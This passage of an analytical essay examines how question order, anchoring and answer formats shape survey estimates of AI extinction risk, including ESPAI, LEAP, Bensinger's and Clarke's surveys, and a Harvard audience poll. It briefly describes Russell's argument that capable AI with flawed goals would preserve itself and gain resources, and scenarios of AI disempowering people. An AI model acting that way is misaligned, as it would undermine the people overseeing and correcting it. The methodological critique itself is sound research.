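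That assumption is a flaw for anyone who wants to know the total risk, because respondents who doubt that such machines are possible have to set their doubt aside. But it is unlikely to explain the alarming figures. The long-run impact question includes the assumption and had a mean answer of 9%, while the extinction question doesn't include it and had means of 14% to 19%. The two questions also differ in other ways, such as the long-run question's requirement to divide 100% among five outcomes, so only a version of that question without the assumption could measure its effect.

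Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, partly because the survey asks about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Version 2 partly addresses this complaint, and it produced higher answers than version 1, so a more specific question would not necessarily lower the answers. A full scenario, with stated capabilities and dates, might lower them by giving people more to doubt.

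In Scientific American, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also raised doubts about who answered. She noted that the six venues include none of the leading conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on opinions.

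Refusals like Dietterich's could matter more, because people who find the questions alarmist probably have lower estimates. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of nonrespondents stayed away because of their opinions, though Grace doubts that the share is so high. Suppose that the share is 10%, that all of these people would have answered 0%, and that everyone else who was invited resembles the respondents. The median of the whole group would then be roughly the 45th percentile of the answers received, which is still 5% according to the AI Impacts FAQ. The median stays the same because many answers cluster at 5% and 10%, which is also why it can jump between those two values.

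In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that any answer to these questions is a guess, because there is no record of similar events and no theory to work from. Averaging many guesses cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not a bias that everyone shares, such as one the percentage format might cause.

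They also explain why a habit of overstating tiny risks is so hard to detect. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. On the usual scoring rules, it would take about a hundred million forecasts, or even a trillion, before the better forecaster was 95% likely to come out ahead. So if AI researchers treat 1% as the smallest number worth writing, you couldn't tell from their record on other questions. This supports the critics' doubts about precision, but it doesn't show that the true risk is lower than 5%. Grace defends the survey partly by arguing that it disproves the claim that nobody working in AI is worried about extinction, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the typical answer is 2% or 10%.

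Narayanan and Kapoor add that the medians published after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament can now anchor later forecasters. The same could happen with ESPAI. The 2023 invitation linked to the previous survey's results, which mention extinction risk some way down the page. In January 2024, news headlines around the world reported a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. AI Impacts ran the survey again later that year but does not appear to have published the results as of December 2026. If the median is 5% again, some respondents may have remembered the number, though this was much less likely in 2016.

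## Preceding questions and earlier answers in AI risk surveys

AI Impacts varied the wording of the extinction question but not its place in the survey. Everyone who reached it had already answered most of the questionnaire, including the long-run impact question.

### Good outcomes beside bad ones

People answering the long-run impact question have to divide 100% among five outcomes, which makes them consider benefits and harms together. The table shows the answers of the 2,704 researchers who responded in 2023 and the medians from two earlier surveys that used similar labels.

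| Outcome | Median, 2016 | Median, 2019 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

In 2023, "extremely bad" and version 1 of the extinction question had the same median, but high answers were less common for "extremely bad". Its mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for version 1, and 38% of researchers gave it at least 10%, compared with 47% for version 1.

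Consistent answers would have produced the opposite pattern. "Extremely bad" covers more outcomes than the extinction question does, and only the long-run impact question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist. A respondent might see a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if the machines exist, an 80% chance that they ever will, and no chance of AI causing extinction otherwise. That respondent should answer the extinction question with at most 8%. A higher answer would make sense if the respondent expected a weaker AI to destroy humanity first or didn't regard permanent disempowerment as extremely bad, but such views would have to be common to explain the difference in the means.

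The good outcomes on the form may have made people more hopeful and so lowered their answers. But the two questions differ in several other ways that could explain the gap.

The five answers must total 100%, which makes high answers awkward. A researcher who puts 70% on "extremely bad" has only 30% left for the other four outcomes, while the extinction question has no such limit. About one researcher in twenty answered 70% or more to version 1. If leaving room for other outcomes had lowered all of these answers to 20%, the mean would have fallen by at least 2.5 percentage points, about a third of the gap.

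Pessimists can also choose "on balance bad". The two bad outcomes together had a mean probability of 27%, compared with 16.2% for extinction. The extinction question has no milder option, so respondents with general worries about AI can express them only by giving extinction a higher probability.

The printed questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) shows a 0 in each of the five answer boxes for the long-run impact question but leaves the box for the extinction question empty. Someone who fills in the more likely long-run outcomes until the total reaches 100% can leave the 0 beside "extremely bad" unchanged.

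To separate these explanations, AI Impacts could ask one random group only for the probability of an extremely bad outcome, and another for the probabilities of all five outcomes without requiring them to total 100%. Any difference between these groups would come from seeing the other outcomes. A third group could get the usual form, and comparing it with the second would show the effect of the required total. All three groups would need to be asked at the same point in the survey.

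Researchers can think about AI's benefits and still report a risk. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes.

The 2016 medians come from the first ESPAI, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The 2019 medians come from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), a separate survey of 524 machine-learning researchers. Its median of 2% for "extremely bad" shows that a list with good and bad outcomes doesn't always produce 5%. But it defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every or almost every task people can do now. ESPAI's definition also requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which may make them seem more dangerous.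 Opinion could also have changed between the surveys, though it would have had to fall after 2016 and recover by 2022, when the ESPAI median was again 5%. The underlying difference in opinion may also have been small, since medians jump between round numbers.

### What came before the extinction question

In the 2022 questionnaire, the questions appeared in this order, though each respondent got only some of them:

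1. When high-level machine intelligence will exist, or when machines will be able to do various jobs
2. Whether AI will greatly speed up technological progress
3. The long-run impact question
4. The causes of progress in AI, progress in the respondent's own field, or disagreements among researchers
5. When AI will be able to do particular tasks
6. An argument that advanced AI is dangerous, or the priority of AI safety research
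7. The extinction question
8. The respondent's background

Many of these questions contain numbers. For example, a question on technological progress labels every probability from 0 to 20% "quite unlikely", and the questions on the causes of progress suggest answers such as 20 and 50. These numbers refer to other quantities, so the experiments on background numbers give little reason to expect a large effect.

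In 2023, AI Impacts changed the question order somewhat and added new questions. Before the long-run impact question, which was the first to mention extinction, about half of the respondents (1,345 people) rated how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The scenarios most often rated as deserving "substantial" or "extreme" concern were false information such as deepfakes (86%), manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian control (73%) and worsening inequality (71%).

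AI Impacts mentions these everyday risks in reply to critics who think the survey concentrates on extinction. But the list also included a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe, and AI systems with the wrong goals reducing people's role in decisions. Both of these risks are close to the loss of control described in version 2 of the extinction question.

The list of scenarios could therefore raise answers through assimilation or lower them through contrast. Respondents rated the scenarios in words, from "no concern" to "extreme concern", so they had no earlier percentage to copy.

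AI Impacts randomly chose about half the respondents to rate the scenarios, and independently assigned the versions of the extinction question. Analysts can therefore test whether rating the scenarios affected answers to the long-run impact and extinction questions by comparing respondents who rated them with those who didn't. With 2,637 answers across the three extinction versions and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, chance differences between the two groups' average answers would usually stay within 2 points. The test could show only the effect of the mixed list, because nobody rated the everyday harms alone.

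A similar comparison is possible for the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument about danger. He argues that a capable machine with imperfectly chosen goals will try to preserve itself and gain resources, and may produce disastrous results while doing exactly what people asked. In 2023, 1,322 people answered questions about this argument and 1,329 answered the question about the priority of safety research. These add up to almost exactly the number who finished the survey, so each block apparently went to about half of them.

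Of those who read Russell's argument, 54% called the problem "very important" or "among the most important problems in the field". If they gave extinction a higher probability than the other half did, the argument may have persuaded them, which isn't necessarily a distortion. The other half also saw "long-term existential risks" mentioned among the examples of safety research. The difference between the halves would therefore measure the effect of the argument compared with a brief mention, which could be smaller than its effect compared with no mention.

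Grace and colleagues report neither comparison. But the anonymised answers are public, and AI Impacts has published a reanalysis of the 2023 data with open-source code. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the 2024 survey, which could provide a second sample if it kept the same random assignment.

The change between 2022 and 2023 is another reason to run the test. The mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. But the mean for version 1 of the extinction question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, when it should have fallen too if researchers had simply become less worried. The new questions and the changed order may have affected answers to the long-run impact question in particular.

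The eleven scenarios are unlikely to explain the whole fall. If they had caused all of it, the half who skipped them would still have averaged about 14%, and the half who rated them only about 4%. The survey also invited authors from four more venues in 2023, although their opinions were similar to the original group's. Respondents were not randomly assigned between the years, so the pattern is only weak evidence of an order effect.

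### Repeating an earlier answer

Respondents can also use their own earlier answers as anchors. Someone who has put 5% on "extremely bad" may repeat that number when asked about extinction. The matching medians of 5% are therefore weaker evidence of a stable opinion than if separate groups had answered the two questions.

But many people can't have repeated their answers. 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, while 47% of those who got version 1 gave at least a 10% chance to extinction. So at least about 9% of the version 1 group must have answered below 10% on the earlier question and 10% or more on extinction. For version 2, where 51% gave extinction at least a 10% chance, the minimum is about 13%. These minimums assume that the randomly chosen groups had answered the earlier question similarly.

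The public data should show how many people wrote exactly the same number twice, but not how many would have chosen that number anyway, because everyone got the long-run impact question first. To find out, AI Impacts would have to reverse the order for a random half of respondents. If those who saw the extinction question first answered it differently, the long-run impact question must have influenced the other half. That influence could come from the number they had already given or from the list of good and bad outcomes, and separating the two would require another group.

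### Particular jobs before all jobs

ESPAI's questions about automation move from particular occupations to all occupations. In 2023, the 774 people who gave dates for the full automation of labour had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do, and estimated when machines would be able to do it, before considering all occupations together.

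In the 2023 survey, respondents who were first asked about a list of jobs put a 50% chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable at 2116. Other randomly chosen respondents, who were asked about high-level machine intelligence without the list, put a 50% chance at 2047. The gap was even larger in 2022, when the dates were 2164 and 2060. It was much smaller for a 10% chance, which the 2023 forecasts put at 2037 and 2027.

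Thinking about the hardest job first could explain part of the gap. Suppose a researcher would have guessed 40 years for full automation, but has just named mathematician as one of the last jobs to be automated and given it 80 years. To be consistent, they now have to answer at least 80 years for all jobs. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by jobs in science (77). The later date might be the better forecast, because the earlier question made people consider a difficulty they would otherwise have missed.

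Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap. They would call it a framing effect if the two questions describe the same event, but they allow that people may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected. Only the question on high-level machine intelligence tells people to assume that science continues undisrupted, which could also make its dates earlier. To isolate the effect of the list, AI Impacts would have to ask some people about full automation without mentioning particular jobs first.

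Another part of the survey suggests that specific questions don't always lead to later dates. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. Grace and colleagues extrapolated from that rate of progress and got a median of 19 years to human-level performance, which was close to the 24 years for high-level machine intelligence and far from the 93 years for full automation. However, the respondents didn't give these dates themselves, and reaching human-level performance in one field is much easier than reaching it in all of them.

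Thinking about particular cases should usually raise estimates of extinction risk. Full automation requires machines to master every job, so one difficult job can delay it for decades. But any one of several dangers could be enough to cause extinction, so a respondent who thinks of another plausible one has a reason to give a higher probability. An earlier question about a specific danger could therefore raise the extinction answer even without an example number to act as an anchor, though a question about obstacles to that danger could lower it.

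### Conditional forecasts after a baseline

Some surveys deliberately ask for a second answer that should differ from the first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study of how large language models (LLMs) might help people make biological weapons. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths, and how that chance would change in 13 scenarios about what AI could do.

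| Situation | Experts' median for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of experts on a test of virology troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop people from bypassing a model's restrictions, and a legal requirement for companies that sell made-to-order genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

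The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% need not be a questionnaire effect. The experts answered two different questions, and someone who thinks that more capable AI would make such attacks easier should give two different probabilities. The baseline is an average over worlds where AI reaches the stated level and worlds where it doesn't:

baseline = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the chance that AI reaches that level in time, and r is the risk if it doesn't. If p is 10%, a baseline of 0.3% requires r to be about 0.17%, which is perfectly consistent. But p can't be more than 20%, because 20% of 1.5% already equals the whole baseline. A person who gave the median answers and thought AI had a 50% chance of reaching that level would be contradicting themselves. (The medians may come from different people, so they can't prove that any individual was consistent or inconsistent.)

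The institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had met this condition by April 2025, matching the top team. The scenario concerned test results in early 2026, and most participants hadn't expected AI to reach that level until after 2030. An expert who still accepted the 1.5% answer should then have raised their overall forecast to about 1.5%. Staying near 0.3% just because it was their original number would be anchoring.

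Experts could also have given conditional answers that were too close to their baseline answers. An expert who would have said 3% if asked only about more capable AI might start from their baseline of 0.3% and stop at 1.5%. Participants shown 13 scenarios may instead infer that each one ought to change their answer, and so exaggerate the difference.

The answers about safeguards are just as ambiguous. The institute reports that both measures together brought the estimated risk back near the baseline, whether AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make the virus. The experts may have thought the measures would work well in either case. They may also have treated the baseline as the normal level of risk and returned to it once the form described the problem as under control.

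To distinguish a reasonable adjustment from the influence of the earlier answer, the institute could ask a randomly chosen group the conditional question without first asking for a baseline. If this group also gave a median of about 1.5%, the baseline would have had little influence. A median of 3% would suggest that giving a baseline had lowered the other group's answers, and a median of 0.5% would suggest that comparison with the baseline had raised them. The summary describes no such group.

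### Risks and benefits in separate survey waves

The Forecasting Research Institute also asks conditional questions in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's ninth wave, from May and June 2026. Panel members estimated the chance, under different scenarios for AI progress, that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

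| Catastrophe caused by AI | Experts' median, slow progress | Experts' median, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The medians for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. In written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, which is a legitimate reason for estimates to depend on the speed of progress.

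If LEAP panel members saw the slow and rapid progress scenarios together, the comparison could have enlarged the difference between their answers. People who write 2% for slow progress will probably feel they should give a clearly higher number for rapid progress. When separate groups saw ESPAI's extinction question with and without a hundred-year limit, the means differed by less than two percentage points, perhaps because nobody could compare the versions. Side-by-side questions help people notice a difference that matters, but they can also make it seem larger than it is. LEAP could check how much of the fivefold increase remains by giving each member only one scenario.

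Questions about other risks may also affect answers about AI. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, compared with 10% for one caused by AI. The institute divided each person's AI estimate by their estimate for any cause. The median ratio was 67%, compared with about 30% in the slow scenario. To be consistent, a person who answers the general question first must give an AI estimate no higher than that answer, while one who answers the AI question first must give a general estimate no lower. The ratio could therefore depend on question order even if everyone answers consistently.

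The wave also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance. The same group's medians for a global catastrophe by 2050 were 1% and 5%, so experts can give small percentages even when they give large ones elsewhere in the survey. The question about the smaller disaster could still have raised the catastrophe estimates somewhat, or lowered them by making a global catastrophe look less likely in comparison.

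After asking the panel about AI risks in May and June, the institute planned to cover the benefits of AI in the next wave and expected those forecasts to be "an interesting counterpoint". In this order, the questions about risks could influence the answers about benefits, but not the other way round. Comparing the two sets of answers wouldn't measure that influence. To measure it, the institute would have to ask a random half of the panel about benefits first.

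### Benefits and risks in public polls

Polls of the general public often cover both the benefits and the risks of AI. AI Impacts lists a 2021 Pew Research Center survey of 10,260 Americans, in which 37% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 18% were more excited than concerned, and 45% felt both equally. Another poll on the list asked about twelve possible good outcomes as well as dangers. In that poll, 63% believed that AI would control too much of everyday life, and 51% believed that people wouldn't be able to control AI. The summaries of these two polls give no results by question order.

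Pollsters could easily add an order experiment like Gallup's by asking a random half of the sample the questions about benefits first. For a question on which opinion is evenly divided, chance differences between the halves would usually stay within about 2 percentage points in a poll the size of Pew's, and within about 4 points in a poll of 2,050 people, the size of one that MITRE and Harris ran in 2022. Even the smaller poll could detect most effects as large as Gallup's, which ranged from 4 to 12 points.

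However, such a poll would measure attitudes, and a change in the share of people who feel concerned can't be converted into a change in the probability people give for extinction. To measure that change, the pollster would also have to ask both halves of the sample for a probability, using the same wording and the same blank answer box.

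## Response options and their ranges in AI risk surveys

ESPAI has AI researchers type a number into an empty field, but other surveys have people pick from a list. The list could influence their answers, as the range of viewing times did in the German television study. The evidence on AI risk comes from comparing surveys that also differ in other ways.

### A list of 33 probabilities

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent a two-question survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because of too little technical research on AI safety. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying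 them wanted. Respondents could write any number. Among the 44 who replied, the median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second.

A reader who collected such estimates was surprised to find these among the highest. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) describes a survey sent to a similar group of researchers the previous August. Sam Clarke reported that its median estimate was only 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

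| | Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | Bensinger's second question, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 135 | About 117 |
| Replies | 75 (56%) | 44 (38%) |
| How people answered | Chose from 33 percentages | Wrote any number |
| Median | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 23% | 40% |
| MIRI staff among those who named an employer | 1 of 43 | 5 of 27 |

The wording should have produced a gap in the opposite direction, because Clarke's question also covered war and the deliberate misuse of AI. Bensinger thought the answer options might partly explain the actual gap. They ranged from 0.0001% to 100%, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. In his view, seeing so many small percentages led respondents to think a low answer was normal. The low options also came first, and on his screen he had to scroll down three pages to reach 65%, but he suspected that this mattered less.

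The middle option on Clarke's list was 20%, compared with 50% on an ordinary percentage scale. Someone who thought their view was about average and chose by position would therefore have given a much lower answer than on an evenly spaced list. The list also had few options for people with very high estimates. One of Bensinger's respondents answered 98% and 96%, and would have had to choose between 95% and 100% on Clarke's list.

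Such a list makes sense because evenly spaced options would hide the difference between a risk of 0.01% and a risk of 5%. The small numbers seem to have affected these specialists much less than the list of rare events affected the public. The first option was one in a million, yet at least half of the specialists chose 10% or more. They may have resisted the low numbers because they already had estimates in mind, or because a list of possible answers contains no real event, such as a lightning strike, to compare with extinction.

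People may choose high probabilities even when a list of options starts with low ones. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom that asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of first matching them. Respondents answered using a drop-down menu that began at 0% and rose in steps of one percentage point, and the median answer was 75%. Their answers might have been higher if the menu had started at 100%, but Müller and Bostrom did not test this.

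### Other reasons for the gap between the surveys

The two surveys reached different people. The five respondents who told Bensinger they worked at MIRI had a mean answer of 80% on the second question. Without them, the overall mean would have been about 35% instead of 40%. Another 17 respondents didn't name an employer, and some of them may also have worked at MIRI. Among the remaining 22, the mean was 28% and the median 26%.

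Leaving out both groups reduces the gap between the means from 17 percentage points to about 5, but the gap between the medians only from 20 to 16. This pattern would appear if Clarke's list drew hesitant people towards small numbers without affecting committed pessimists, but also if Clarke's sample included more people with low estimates. Clarke and colleagues contacted a wider range of organisations, including some that did not mainly work on advanced AI, and left out OpenAI and DeepMind.

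The questions also differed in ways that confused respondents. One of Bensinger's respondents wasn't sure whether "drastically less" valuable included a wonderful future that could have been even better, and gave a compromise between the two readings. Another answered 50% to the second question but said that on a narrower reading it might be 15%. That 35-point difference is almost as large as the gap between the surveys' means and medians combined.

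Clarke's definition caused confusion too. It covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A reader commenting on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed out that this technically included a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented had it been built in time. The survey's organisers said they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear. Clarke also suspected that some respondents had read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, which would have lowered their answers.

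Bensinger's respondents may also have known what he thought. His survey grew out of an online argument in which he had criticised a low estimate of AI risk. He had quoted his own prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of permanent, drastic harm from unsolved technical problems. He acknowledged that people who followed the argument might have anchored on this prediction, and that others might have wanted to give an answer he would approve of. If respondents were trying to please him, their answers still fell short of his prediction. On the first question, which was close to that prediction, only 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations gave more than 10%.

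Social pressure could have lowered answers in the earlier survey. One respondent recalled feeling odd about answering 65% when they expected respected colleagues to say 10%. They gave their real estimate anyway, but a list with many small numbers could have made others less willing to do so.

Clarke attributed the gap to a combination of wording, chance, the forum argument and the number of MIRI staff. The means change when MIRI staff and people without a named employer are left out, so the sample mattered. Nobody has measured the effect of the list, because neither survey gave some of its respondents a different list.

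### Dividing a catastrophe into scenarios

Clarke and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that an AI catastrophe had happened and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it. Three scenarios involved AI systems with the wrong goals, one was war and one was misuse. A sixth option covered everything else.

The mean answers for the five named scenarios were all between 15% and 18%. Someone with no opinion who divided 100% evenly among the six options would give each 16.7%. The median respondent put a total of 50% on the three scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals, the same as an even split. If the form had combined those three into one option and divided war into nuclear, biological and conventional war, the share for AI with the wrong goals might have been much smaller.

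But few respondents can have divided the total evenly, since 96% gave at least one option 10% or less. Every scenario also got at least 70% from someone, so strong opinions in different directions could have averaged out to nearly equal shares. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, so the division into six options may have influenced many of them without leading anyone to write 16.7%.

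### Seven boxes at a Harvard book talk

The seven boxes at the Harvard event in March 2026 each had a range and a description. In their calculations, Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of the chosen range as each person's answer.

| Range | Description | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | Unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | Possible but unlikely | 30% |
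| 40–60% | Roughly a coin flip | 50% |
| 60–80% | More likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | Very likely | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | Near certain | 97.5% |

About 180 people came. They answered anonymously on their phones before and after a 13-minute talk by Soares, a longer conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and questions from the audience. Among the 89 who completed both rounds, the median, counted by midpoints, rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

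The median moved so far because it had to jump from one box's midpoint to the next. Most people (61%) chose the same box both times, while 29 people moved up and 6 moved down. A change from 59% to 61% would have counted as a rise of 20 percentage points, and a change from 41% to 59% would have counted as no change. The boxes were the same in both rounds, so they can't have caused the upward movement, but they affected how large it looked.

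People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. The groups are too small to prove much, but the pattern fits the evidence that people with settled estimates are harder to influence.

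### Replacing answers with midpoints

Counting each answer as the midpoint of its range can change the average even if the ranges don't affect what people think. Suppose five people believe the chance of extinction is 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. Their average is 3.8%. On the Harvard form, the first three would choose "Under 5%" and count as 2.5% each, while the other two would choose "5–20%" and count as 12.5% each. The average would then be (3 × 2.5 + 2 × 12.5) / 5 = 6.5%, which is 1.7 times the average of their actual beliefs.

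The average rises because the answers in the second box lie near its lower end. Answers would probably fall there in a real survey too, since 5% and 10% are popular answers and both are below 12.5%. If the researchers who answered version 1 of ESPAI's extinction question had used these boxes and chosen the ranges that contained their answers, their median would have been 12.5% instead of 5%.

Using midpoints also means the average can't fall below 2.5%, even if every respondent considers extinction practically impossible. Someone who would have answered "1 in 30 million" in the 1-in-X format would count as 2.5%, the same as someone who believes the chance is 4%. Because 20% appears in two boxes, a person who believes exactly that could count as either 12.5% or 30%, depending on an arbitrary choice between them. The same problem occurs at 40%, 60% and 80%.

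Midpoints alone can't explain the difference between the researchers and the Harvard audience, since a recoded median of 12.5% is still far below 50%. The boxes may also have influenced which answer people chose. Nine of the options on Clarke's list would fit inside the lowest Harvard box, and five of the seven Harvard boxes lie above 20%, so the Harvard form made high answers look more ordinary. The descriptions may have mattered too, since someone who thinks there is an alarming 3% chance of extinction may not want to tick a box described as including "impossible".

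But this audience was unusually worried even when answering a question without percentages. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. The boxes can't have caused that difference, so it must come from the kind of people who attended, the later date or other differences between the surveys. Any of these could also have raised the audience's estimates of extinction risk, so the gap between 5% and 50% can't be attributed to the boxes.

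### Three scenarios for AI progress

Response options that are descriptions instead of numbers can also set a range. LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Panel members predicted what percentage of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The question was about AI capabilities, not catastrophe.

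In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and make songs as good as a major label's, and robots in some homes can load the dishwasher. Bouchard considered this close to human-level AI and put its chance by 2030 well below 1 in 1,000. She feared that calling it "slow" would anchor respondents' estimates, and said the lowest option should have described little or no progress.

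One of the report's authors replied that people who expected less progress could still choose the slow scenario, because the question asked only for the best match. Some panel members had said that AI had already reached that level. Adding scenarios would have covered more possibilities but lengthened an already long survey, and other LEAP questions allowed for much less progress. The author agreed that wording always matters and said the institute was testing its effects within LEAP.

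The list may influence people's answers even when they can choose "slow". In the German television study, the range changed what people reported, although heavy viewers could choose the top box on either form. Someone who sees that the researchers' slowest scenario includes robots in the kitchen may conclude that experts expect a great deal of progress, and move some of their own forecast from "slow" to "moderate".

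Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, found the answers reassuring. Experts gave the slow scenario an average of only 28%, so most of them apparently didn't think it set too high a minimum. Bouchard replied that if they had given it 95%, people could have said the experts had seen through the framing. Since either result could be taken as evidence against a bias, she argued, neither could rule one out, and only a second version of the question would show whether the options mattered. The answers do show that the experts disagreed with Bouchard about AI, but not what they would have said if the list had included stagnation.

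Later events made part of the slow scenario look less ambitious. In another LEAP wave, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that actual results soon suggested this forecast was much too low. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an Anthropic model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with an 80% success rate. If the scenarios had made the panel expect too much progress, the effect was too weak to make its programming forecasts too high.

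Surveys can get different answers even when they use the same scenarios. In early 2026, economists on the panel gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress, and their median for rapid progress was 20%. In a separate survey that used the same scenarios and mostly ran a little earlier, economists gave 10%. So a difference of this size between two surveys with different options would be weak evidence that the options caused it.

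### How the institute reported the answers

The institute had also misreported what the panel's answers meant. The original report and its online announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario.

Suppose a panel member believes there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, they expect 10% to choose it anyway, because people will judge the same technology differently. The average share they expect is

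0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

so 26% is a sensible answer from someone who believes the chance is 20%. By the same assumptions, an answer of 23% would correspond to a chance of about 16%. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, who set out the problem with a similar calculation, added that the best answer depends on how the institute scores forecasts. It used squared error, which rewards giving the average. If it had used absolute error, the same person should have answered 10%, the share they think more likely.

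Probably few respondents worked this out. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and at least one experienced forecaster on the panel admitted misunderstanding it. Some respondents may have given their own probability of rapid progress, and others predicted the vote.

By early December 2025, after criticism from Bouchard and titotal, the institute had corrected the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger defended the design because a future vote gives the institute something to score forecasts against, and said the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings. titotal agreed that the error didn't invalidate the other questions, but still wanted the institute to ask experts directly how likely each scenario was. In its spring 2026 wave, the institute asked experts for the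 probability that more than half of the panel would agree, in a vote before 2100, that human-level AI existed. The median answer was 80%.

The choice of scenarios began to affect estimates of catastrophe when the Forecasting Research Institute used them in its questions about major risks. The median expert put the risk for 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Suppose the figure for moderate progress were 5%, and an expert gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios probabilities of 28%, 49% and 23%. The overall risk would be about 5.3%. If a different list of scenarios led the expert to move ten percentage points from "rapid" to "slow", the overall risk would fall to about 4.5%. That change is small compared with the differences between surveys, but it assumes that the risk within each scenario stays the same. Someone who expected AI to stagnate might put the risk far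 below 2%, but the survey had no scenario for stagnation.

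## Tests of ways to reduce these effects

Survey designers can try to reduce these effects by warning, paying or training respondents, or by changing the questionnaire. Psychologists have tested warnings, payments and training for decades, mostly on questions with known answers. There is far less evidence on changing the questionnaire, especially for catastrophic risks.

### Warnings and rewards

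In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) asked 408 psychology students how many doctors were listed in the Charlottesville, Virginia, phone book. All but a control group first copied down a large ID number and compared it with the number of doctors. Most of them also read one of seven versions of a warning that a number in people's heads can affect their later answers.

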